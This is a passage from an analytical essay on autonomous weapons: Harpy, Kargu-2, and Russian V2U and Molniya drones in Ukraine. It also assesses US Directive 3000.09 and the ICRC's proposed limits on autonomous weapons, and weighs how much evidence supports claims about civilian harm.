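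Harpy's narrow target profile greatly reduces the number of objects it could mistake for a target. The searching munition in the earlier example examined about a hundred civilian vehicles and, with a 1% error rate, produced one false alarm. Harpy's seeker would not detect any of those vehicles unless they carried a radar. It is most likely to mistake other transmitters for targets, such as radars at airports or on ships. If ten of these were in the area and the seeker wrongly matched 1% of them, it would produce 0.1 false alarms on average.

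A signal can reveal the type of radar without revealing who owns it. If both armies have bought the same model, only the boundaries of the search area protect friendly crews. Soldiers may also enter the wrong frequencies, and the enemy can transmit false signals. A decoy transmitter on the roof of an apartment block, for example, could fit the target profile. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* warns that misleading data could make such a munition crash away from its target or return to where it was launched.

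### Who is beside the radar

Harpy's seeker identifies the transmitter but does not detect the people around it. Suppose an area contains four enemy radars, one of them beside occupied flats. If Harpy is equally likely to attack each radar, it has a one in four chance of diving at the one beside the flats, no matter how accurate its seeker is.

That strike would not necessarily be disproportionate, because destroying a radar that guides missiles may save many aircrew. But the commander has to estimate the harm before launch without knowing which radar Harpy will attack. IAI advertises that soldiers can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This is useful against hidden or mobile batteries, but it may leave the commander with little basis for the estimate.

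A commander can reduce the risk by limiting the search area to uninhabited land, launching when few people are in the area, or setting a short flight time if the version allows it. An enemy who knows this may move radars into towns, and the attacker then has to leave those radars alone or use a weapon that lets a person check the target before the strike.

IAI sells such a weapon, the Mini Harpy, which it unveiled in 2019. The Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and cameras. The seeker can point the cameras at a signal's source so that an operator can inspect it and approve or refuse the attack. IAI's brochure *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists a "Man in the Loop" as a feature "to avoid collateral damage". The manufacturer thus acknowledges that an operator can prevent harm that a radar seeker cannot. But IAI also offers a fully autonomous option, which needs no data link that an enemy could jam.

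### Does Harpy disprove the rule?

Harpy is a mobile, offensive weapon that chooses its own targets without supervision, and several armies have bought it over three decades. Militaries therefore don't limit that choice to fixed, supervised weapons. Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. The usual argument for autonomy, that people react too slowly, only partly explains Harpy's design. A person could often approve a dive in time if a link were available, but links are unreliable deep in enemy territory, and some radars transmit only briefly.

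Defenders of the rule can answer that Harpy has had few imitators. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2014) found it curious that many countries built vehicle defences while Harpy was the only wide-area search-and-attack weapon in use. Technical difficulty alone could not explain this, because the technology was decades old and not especially sophisticated. The United States had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s but withdrew it in the 1990s, and it never deployed Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar weapon.

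The exception has since grown somewhat. By 2017 Boulanin had identified four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. Taiwan planned to build 104 of its Chien Hsiang, which resembles Harpy and can reportedly fly 1,000 km. Watts and Bode say Chien Hsiang may be able to attack radars without direct supervision. According to *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026), Palladyne AI agreed in June 2026 to make and market the three weapons for the US Department of War, but this agreement is not an order.

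A narrow target profile can partly substitute for a constrained environment. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that Harpy remains predictable because a person selects its area and frequencies in advance and it cannot learn or change those rules. The commentary concedes that a risk of collateral damage remains.

This reply is convincing about mistaken engagements, because a weapon that ignores nearly everything civilians own can search a populated area with fewer mistakes than one that looks for vehicles or people. But "predictable" here refers only to the type of object that Harpy attacks. Its users still cannot predict which radar it will find, when it will strike or who will be there. A strike on a radar can therefore still harm bystanders, a risk that is absent in an empty desert and that a list of frequencies cannot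 remove.

Harpy's short life also limits the damage. Brookings compares loitering munitions to airborne mines, but a Harpy runs out of fuel within hours, while a mine can last for decades. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, another CNAS report, argues that the damage from a failure depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the weapon runs before someone can correct it. A Harpy can run for a long time before anyone can correct it, but it has only one warhead, so it can carry out only one mistaken attack. A malfunctioning gun may carry out several before its operator stops it. This protection is weaker when an army launches many Harpys together, because they may all have the same error in their libraries.

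### A thin combat record

Public evidence about Harpy's use in war is poor. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no war, date or result. It also claims over 40 years of field experience, which is hard to reconcile with Boulanin's account that the first such weapons were developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The most specific reports concern the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nautiyal (2025) wrote in *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* that India had used Harpy against Pakistani air defences. NDTV's coverage described Harpy in such similar wording that the two reports may share a source. But official sources quoted in press clippings from DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, named Harop as the weapon sent against air defences in Karachi and Lahore.

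Pakistan named the Harop too. Its military said it had shot down 25 of them, according to Asia News Network's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025). It also said a drone had hit a military target near Lahore and wounded soldiers, according to Altman (2025), *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims*. India said it had destroyed an air defence system in Lahore. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, but they had no obvious reason to agree on the wrong model, so Harop seems more likely. Even so, it is unclear whether operators selected the targets. Drones of any model can also hurt people where they fall when they are shot down over cities.

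Harop's earlier use is better documented. During fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, an Armenian official said an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. Boulanin reports that Azerbaijan struck six targets with Harops, including the bus, artillery and air defences, and reportedly kept a human in the loop. A bus does not normally transmit radar signals, so Harpy's seeker would have had no signal to home in on, and the seven deaths are poor evidence about autonomous attacks on radars. They are also not clearly incidental harm, because the volunteers may have been lawful targets. Azerbaijan used Harop again to destroy air defences in its 2020 war with Armenia, and an Azerbaijani official called it very effective against the Armenian military.

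None of these accounts confirms that a Harpy selected and struck a radar by itself in combat, or that one harmed a civilian. So few strikes are known that the lack of confirmed harm is weak evidence about the risk. Even if 30 documented strikes had harmed no civilians, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 10% of strikes, at the usual 95% confidence level. To estimate the rate, investigators would need to know how many Harpys armies have launched, where each one fell and who was nearby.

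## Drones that pick targets in Libya and Ukraine

Harpy searches for radars, which few civilians own. Since 2020, reports from Libya and Ukraine have described smaller drones that use cameras to find trucks, soldiers or fuel tanks. Many of these targets look like things civilians own, and the drones often fly where no operator can reach them by radio. If the reports are right, these drones are less like the usual fixed, supervised weapons than anything else in service except mines. Much of the evidence comes from governments at war and companies that sell drones, so it calls for more caution than most.

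### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, wrote that drones then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It named the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

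The passage says that either remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons attacked the convoys and soldiers, without saying which weapon hit what. Many people have read it as the first report of a machine choosing to attack human beings, but it doesn't establish that this happened. A weapon programmed to attack without a link to an operator may still have had one during the attack, and a person may have been using it. The passage also gives no date or place for any Kargu-2 strike, and reports no deaths from one.

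The panel would have had trouble finding out more. Theatrum Belli, a French military website, says the investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and relied on testimony and social media. It is hard to see how they could have known that nobody was controlling the drones without equipment to intercept the radio signals. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the finding takes up little of the 548-page document, and the United Nations declined to comment on it.

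STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its chief executive said that the drone strikes only after an operator confirms the target and that the operator can abort at any time. But Hayir's *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* describes an STM video that shows both an autonomous and a manual mode, and concludes that the Kargu-2 is an autonomous weapon regardless of how it was used in Libya.

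The video is weaker evidence than Hayir suggests. It describes a drone that flies to coordinates the operator has entered and strikes there, which many cruise missiles also do. The drone also recognises and tracks targets automatically, so it might need only a software change to choose among them, but the video does not show whether it already could. The Kargu-2 was very probably in Libya, since the panel listed its delivery as a Turkish violation of the embargo. It may have attacked autonomously there, but this is unproven.

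Watts and Bode can often tell from brochures what the loitering munitions in their catalogue might do by themselves, but they cannot say for any of the 24 whether an army has used its autonomous features.

### What the software on a drone does

In Ukraine, people use the word "autonomous" for at least four functions, and only the last involves the drone choosing its own target.

| Function | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Use by late 2026 |
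|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Matches camera images to stored pictures of the ground | Operator | Common on both sides |
| Recognition | Marks objects such as vehicles in the video | Operator | Routine in Ukraine |
| Lock-on | Follows an object the pilot has marked and steers into it | Operator | Large-scale on both sides |
| Selection | Looks for learned types of object and attacks one | Drone | Tests and some Russian attacks |

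Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian investigation of Russian weapons, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Camera navigation helps a drone reach its destination when the enemy jams or falsifies satellite signals. The drone may get lost if its pictures are out of date, but it does not choose its target.

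Recognition software points out vehicles that the pilot might otherwise miss. Lock-on software follows a target the pilot has already marked. It can track the same patch of the image from one frame to the next without identifying whether the patch shows a tank or a tractor. If smoke covers the target or another vehicle passes in front of it, the software may start following the wrong thing.

According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), drones on both sides sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone. These drones are still semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because a person selected the target.

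Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, came close to the boundary between human and machine target selection. Just Security reports that operators picked the targets on their screens, but that the drones could also identify and rank targets and continue after losing the signal. Such autonomy is relatively unlikely to harm civilians at an airfield, because bombers are large and distinctive and few civilians are nearby.

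### How jamming removes the operator

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks that link, most of them crash or drift off course, according to Bondar and Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026). Armies therefore have a strong reason to let drones finish an attack without a pilot.

But the operator also needs the link to stop an attack, so jamming removes supervision as well as making autonomy more useful. A drone pilot usually has enough time to decide but can't intervene once the link is jammed, whereas Phalanx and Trophy fire automatically because people are too slow.

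The earlier a drone loses contact with its pilot, the more the scene can change before it strikes. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses contact 400 metres from a truck that its pilot has marked. It hits the truck 20 seconds later. A pedestrian can walk about 28 metres in that time and may step into danger, but the scene is mostly the one the pilot saw. A drone that flies 80 km at 60 km/h before choosing a target arrives 80 minutes after anyone last made a decision about it, and perhaps nobody has ever looked at the place where it strikes.

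Engineers could program a drone to ditch in a field when it loses contact. This would protect civilians better, but it would also let the enemy stop an attack by jamming the signal, so an army under pressure is unlikely to choose it.

Some drones instead defeat jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and the ability to abort. But Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that each of these drones still needs its own operator. CSIS puts the crew for a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its camera) at three to six people. Saving manpower would therefore be a reason for autonomy even without jamming.

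### What is known about the V2U

Russia's V2U is the best-documented drone that reportedly chooses its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published an analysis of recovered V2Us in June 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone carries a 2.9 kg warhead, a good camera, a downward-facing laser rangefinder and a drive that stores images of the ground. Estimates of the electric version's range run from 40 to 80 km. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025, and by May Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

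The directorate said the drone's main feature is the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone's computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a small module from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition on board.

The Jetson module alone is weak evidence that the drone picks its own targets, since many companies use Jetson computers in robots and in drones with human pilots. A Russian operator can also steer the V2U manually over Ukraine's phone network, because the drone contains a mobile-phone router and a Ukrainian SIM card. Recovered hardware therefore shows what a V2U could do, but not whether a person or the software chose the target of a particular strike.

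Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who has inspected V2Us, reported that in May 2025 seven of them formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. Long War Journal suggests that if the drones chose these targets themselves, the software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have trained it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian soldiers use them. Alternatively, a person may have been flying the drones by phone link.

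Later reports do not establish how often the V2U operates autonomously. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025 and describes it as choosing its own targets.

CSIS seems to contradict the Ukrainian account, probably because it defines "true" autonomy strictly. It wrote that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning full autonomy on board the drone, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Yet in the same paper it calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says that Russia is already fielding such systems. CSIS's ideal drone receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and decides how to strike it. A V2U that follows a programmed route and attacks the first truck it recognises would not meet that standard,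 but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Stronger evidence came from another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts and officials believe nobody was flying it. It was in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas.

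The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could have called the drones back. They do not show that the drones chose their targets, because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The investigators' evidence for target selection comes from the module's unencrypted memory, which reportedly held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

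An operator had apparently sent the drone to this gas station to find a propane tank by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

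The account has weaknesses. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the newspaper photographed wreckage from other drones in the attacks, not the one that killed the three people. Still, several kinds of evidence are consistent with each other, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product.

Even if every detail is right, the label "fully autonomous" is debatable, because a person chose the gas station and the drone chose a tank inside it. Under the American definition, the tanks at one station could arguably count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The drone more clearly meets the ICRC's test for an autonomous weapon, because a match between the camera image and a general profile of propane tanks was supposed to trigger the strike.

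The three deaths also do not appear to have resulted from a recognition error. The drone was looking for a tank and hit a building on the way, so software that recognised tanks perfectly would not have prevented the deaths. The most important decision was a person's choice to send an explosive drone, with no means of recall, to a gas station in a city. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building or given up the attack.

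### Ukraine's tests and the position in December 2026

Ukraine has tried similar weapons. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In a single test, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target within a set area. Operators later sent piloted drones to check and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

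Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the test took place near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. The company inferred from the bodies at the site that its drones had killed the soldiers, but this is weak evidence because many other weapons on the battlefield could have killed them. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

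According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine has since been using Russian-occupied Crimea to test drones that select their own targets. No deaths have been reported from these tests. Russia has reportedly been testing its own drones of this kind in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In August, Ukrainian intelligence also reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M.

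By December 2026, Russian drones have probably selected targets in combat repeatedly without an operator, and at least one such attack has probably killed civilians. Such attacks remain a small part of the war. Meduza reported in August that the only machine vision used at scale was lock-on after a pilot had chosen the target. The Molfar investigation attributes the reports of drones and missiles that choose their own targets to Ukrainian intelligence. Nobody has published a count of autonomous strikes.

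### Trucks and soldiers as targets

A camera records only a target's appearance, which is a less reliable sign that the target is lawful than a missile's speed or a radar's signal.

Calibre Defence expects software to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily because little else looks like them. But both armies keep much of their armour away from the front and drive there in ordinary cars and vans. These are hard to classify as military or civilian unless the drone's camera happens to capture uniformed soldiers getting in. Better recognition does not help, because correctly identifying a white van does not show whether soldiers or civilians are using it.

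Battlefield conditions also change the images a drone's camera captures. Nets and branches hide a vehicle's outline, and a mesh cage against drones gives a tank a shape that may be missing from the training pictures. A burnt-out tank may still look enough like a working one for a drone to target it. Calibre Defence adds that computer vision can become unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. Shelling that flattens a village can therefore disrupt the drone's navigation as well as its search for targets, in addition to the false detections that bad weather and clutter cause.

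People are even harder to identify as targets. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), a September 2026 article for the Russian state outlet RT, reported a statement by Beskrestnov that Russian software can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. This profile is more selective than the heat and motion that sentry guns use, but it still fails when a wounded soldier is lying beside a rifle, or when a police officer or hunter is carrying one.

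The image may also be too coarse to distinguish a rifle from a rake. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance of 200 metres, the image spans about 231 metres, so each metre takes up about eight pixels. Seen from the side, a seven-metre tank would be about 58 pixels long and a standing person about 14 pixels tall. A rifle or rake one metre long would be about eight pixels long and less than one pixel thick. At 50 metres, it would appear four times as long, but a drone diving at 20 metres per second would have only two and a half seconds left to break off its attack.

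### A front line and a town

A drone's search area can partly compensate for poor target recognition. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, most moving vehicles are military, so even a crude recogniser will usually pick a lawful target. In a town, where few vehicles are military, the same recogniser could be wrong most of the time.

The test near Chasiv Yar was an extreme case of this approach. If a drone attacks anything it finds in an area, distinguishing soldiers from civilians depends almost entirely on where the area's boundary is drawn, and the boundary doesn't distinguish one army from the other. InternetUA notes that such an attack takes careful planning and risks friendly fire as well as civilian deaths, and the risk is worst where the two sides' positions are close together and change hands.

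Areas described as emptied are also rarely empty. Some residents stay near the front because they are old, poor or looking after animals, and an army launching drones from the other side cannot easily tell where they are. Like the refugees who cross the Korean DMZ, they may be few but still make up a large share of the people a drone detects when there is little military activity.

Range also affects the risk to civilians. The Kargu-2 can stay in the air for about half an hour, which limits how far it can stray from the fighting. A V2U with a range of 80 km can fly well beyond the emptied strip, so a weapon that might be tolerable over a trench line can also reach a market. In both Velykyi Burluk and Zaporizhzhia, civilians were going about their business when the drones arrived.

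### Civilian deaths from piloted drones

Short-range drones already harm many civilians in Ukraine. The UN's human rights monitoring mission there recorded 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by such drones in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024.

Most of these drones had human pilots, so the figures do not measure the effect of autonomy. The increase may largely reflect the use of more drones with longer range. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands a month. To isolate the effect of autonomy, investigators would first have to identify which drones selected their own targets, then compare their harm per strike with that of piloted drones in similar places.

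The figures are relevant to supervision because a pilot with a camera can often watch the target until the last moment, a better view than most artillery crews get. Thousands of civilians were still hurt, whether because pilots misjudged what they saw, lost control of the drone or attacked civilians on purpose.

### Whether onboard guidance prevents stray strikes

Misson (2026), in *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, notes that some experts think autonomy makes AI weapons safer for civilians, while the ICRC strongly opposes using them without human involvement. STM makes a similar safety claim in its video, advertising an autonomous, precise hit with minimal collateral damage.

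The argument is plausible for lock-on, which keeps a jammed drone on its target. Without it, the drone may drift off course and come down on a house with its explosive still on board. Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 5.7 drones would miss for every hit without such guidance and about 0.3 with it, so the same number of hits would produce roughly one-seventeenth as many stray drones.

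That estimate covers military success, and nobody appears to have measured the effect on civilians. Many stray drones land in fields and hurt no one, so reducing misses may not prevent much harm. An army whose drones hit more often may also attack more targets, including some it previously avoided because they were near homes. If a pilot mistakes a civilian car for a military one and marks it, a more accurate drone is more likely to hit it.

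The estimate also does little to support the case for drones that choose their own targets. Lock-on already keeps a jammed drone on course once a person has looked at the target. Letting the drone select the target as well saves manpower and extends its reach beyond the radio link, but adds the risk that it will select the wrong one. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia hit the building next door despite its onboard guidance.

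## Rules that tie autonomy to place and supervision

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia flew into a city to find a propane tank, and nobody could recall it. A rule could have prohibited that attack because of the place, the type of target or the lack of an operator. American policy relies mainly on supervision and on what a weapon defends. The ICRC wants a treaty that would also keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree to start negotiating a treaty.

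### The American senior review and its exemptions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". It does not prohibit any type of weapon or require a person to approve each shot.

Its main control is a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's head of research joins them for the first, and its head of acquisition for the second.

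At the first review, the officials check that the weapon can keep to its commander's limits on time and area, and that its design and planned use take account of risks to anything that is not a target. By the second review, developers must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could lead to failures. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

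Many weapons are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation or vehicle with people in it. To qualify, these defensive weapons must fire at objects rather than people, and the attacks they stop must be either "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. Phalanx, the land-based C-RAM gun and Trophy on a crewed tank all seem to fit, and a Patriot battery defending a base probably does too. An automatic sentry gun would need the review because it targets people. Harpy would also need it because it searches for targets without a supervisor.

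Exempt weapons still need ordinary acquisition approval, testing and a legal review, and officials must record why each one is exempt. The conditions for exemption closely match the reasons why militaries delegate to defensive weapons. But none of the conditions concerns nearby civilians, so a gun in a city qualifies as easily as one in a desert. The restriction to objects also gives people only limited protection, because a crewed aircraft, such as the British Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, presumably counts as an object.

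### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The US Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version widens the exemptions but puts more emphasis on where weapons are used.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defence of sites with people | Static defence of the site | Also covers networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Exempt defence of crewed vehicles | Weapons on board | Also covers networked weapons |
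| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt if an operator supervises |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Substantially different environment | No specific rule | New senior review for modified versions of approved weapons |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact | Must not select new targets | No equivalent clause |

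In networked defence, a weapon in one place protects a site in another. This lets an army cover several bases with fewer weapons, but an interception may happen above people who live near neither the weapon nor the base. The operator may also be too far from the weapon to cut its power, which is a simple safeguard.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than the others because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming. It is also harder to justify. An interception that saves only a machine usually brings less military advantage than one that saves a crew, so the same risk to bystanders is more likely to be excessive.

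The rule on new environments implies that officials approve a weapon only for particular conditions. A modified version needs another senior review if its intended surroundings, targets, missions or software differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. However, the rule applies only to weapons that have already passed a senior review, so it doesn't cover exempt weapons. It also refers to "modified versions", so it is unclear whether it covers an unmodified weapon moved to a new place.

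The clause on lost contact, which would have been relevant to the jammed drones in Ukraine, required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing targets when its link failed. The 2023 text drops this explicit design requirement but keeps some of the protection, because a drone that is meant to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior review.

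A presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, but by early December no new text appeared to be public, so it is unknown whether the update will change the exemptions or the senior review.

### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC bases its proposal on its view that commanders must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but the laws of war require people to decide whether an attack is lawful. Activation is the last point at which a person is certain to make that decision. Nobody can assess an unlimited range of possible strikes, so the commander has to restrict what the weapon may attack and where it may operate.

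Restricting a weapon's target types, locations and hours of operation leaves a commander fewer situations to assess. If a weapon could strike any of five types of target, at any of 100 places, in any of 24 hours, the commander would have 12,000 combinations to consider. With one type of target, four places and two hours, there would be eight. A commander could probably assess eight situations properly, but would have to rely on generalisations for 12,000.

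One reason to place the judgement at activation is that the legal duties might otherwise begin when nobody is watching. That could happen if, as some objectors might argue, an attack begins only when the weapon selects its target. The ICRC also points to the rules on mines in Amended Protocol II, which apply several of the duties for attacks from the time soldiers lay the mine.

Another objection is that commanders never know exactly who will be present when a weapon lands, since someone may walk into a street while an artillery shell is in the air. The ICRC accepts that other weapons raise some of the same difficulties, but to a lesser degree. This seems right, because a shell lands within a minute or two at a place someone chose, while a searching munition may strike hours after launch at a place nobody has looked at.

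### What the ICRC would prohibit and limit

The ICRC would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would probably include a weapon that changes its own targeting through machine learning after activation. The ICRC has similar doubts about complex swarms, because drones that respond to one another may behave in ways that none of them would alone. The prohibition would clearly not cover Phalanx, which uses a few fixed tests of speed and direction.

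The second prohibition covers weapons that target people. A person's legal status may depend on facts that no sensor can detect. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base may be a lawful target until the theft is over if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons for personal profit. Even people disagree about what some signals mean. Belgium and France are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a request to talk.

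All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and radars. A hotel that houses troops can be a lawful target only while they use it, and a requisitioned truck may return to civilian use an hour after the weapon's launch. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in that time. Under this limit, Harpy could still attack radars, but the drone in Zaporizhzhia could not have searched for a propane tank.

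The remaining limits concern how long the weapon is active, how large an area it covers, how many strikes it makes and whether civilians are present. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also wants an operator to be able to watch the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, it would accept a weapon without this supervision, provided the weapon can destroy or neutralise itself and has a backup that deactivates it.

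Weapons law already contains some rules about place. For example, a 1980 protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons (those designed to start fires or burn people) within concentrations of civilians. The ICRC wants states to adopt its proposed limits on autonomous weapons before military practice changes. It notes that states renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used either widely. It may soon be too late to do the same with autonomous weapons, since Russian drones have probably already chosen their own targets in Ukrainian cities.

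The limit on places with civilians is the most demanding part of the proposal and goes further than some current practice. Taken literally, it would prevent a tank crew from leaving Trophy in automatic mode on any inhabited street. The crew could not approve each interception instead, because rockets arrive too quickly. Israel and other countries that have bought Trophy are unlikely to accept this, and the ICRC would have to persuade them that the danger to bystanders outweighs the risk to the crew's lives.

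### Governments that consider existing law sufficient

Russia argues that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia has also argued that international talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

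According to a UN transcript of a discussion of the 2026 expert report on autonomous weapons, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that the talks should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

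Some governments take a position in between. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, includes draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries in its list *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles set out prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" existing humanitarian law. So a government can consider existing law adequate and still want a document that explains how it applies to autonomous weapons.

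The ICRC partly agrees with the case for existing law. It derives its own limits from that law, and says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of them. But it says that states disagree about what the law requires, and that the law leaves some ethical and humanitarian questions unanswered. A treaty would settle some of those disagreements for the states that joined it.

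Supporters of existing law can reply that a general rule such as proportionality applies to weapons nobody has invented yet and allows a commander to treat an empty valley differently from a market. A treaty that instead lists permitted targets and places may prohibit a fairly safe use or overlook a dangerous one. But outsiders can seldom check how a commander applied a general rule, while they can more easily find out whether an army switched on an automatic gun in a town.

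The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US Defense Department's directive reflects a related argument, that the right amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, because a Harop operator can have much longer to judge a target than a sailor supervising Phalanx. But someone has to decide what the standard requires in each case, and the directive largely leaves that to the department's own reviewers and commanders.

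Another argument against strict limits is that better recognition could reduce civilian harm. If a computer distinguishes rockets from helicopters more reliably than a tired soldier, keeping the soldier in charge may lead to more deaths. This argument is plausible for mistaken engagements, since Aegis had the airliner's altitude right when the crew of the *Vincennes* did not, but it is much less plausible for incidental harm.

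### Moving a gun from a desert to a city

Suppose an automatic gun protects a desert base from rockets and mortar shells. Its operator can stop it at any time, and nobody lives within five kilometres. The army then moves the unmodified gun to a base in the middle of a city. The table shows how the American policy, the ICRC's proposal and existing law would apply at each site.

| Rule | Desert base | City base |
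|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Exempt | Exempt |
| US monitoring and testing | Tests cover desert conditions | Further tests probably necessary |
| ICRC limit on targets | Met | Met |
| ICRC limit on places with civilians | Met | Not met |
| ICRC requirement for supervision | Met | Doubtful, because the operator has only seconds |
| Proportionality under existing law | Little civilian harm expected | Commander needs a new estimate |

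The move would not trigger a senior review under American policy, because the gun still defends a site with people in it and still fires at objects. The 2023 rule on new environments would not apply either, because the gun never went through the original review.

The directive does apply weaker safeguards to exempt weapons. The service that owns the gun must watch for changes in the gun's surroundings that call for more testing. Commanders must use it in ways consistent with its earlier tests, so a gun tested only in a desert arguably should not fire automatically in a city until someone has tested it for those conditions. Because the department's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, the new tests should also cover where fragments fall. These duties are useful, but the service could carry them out badly without the senior reviewers hearing about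 it.

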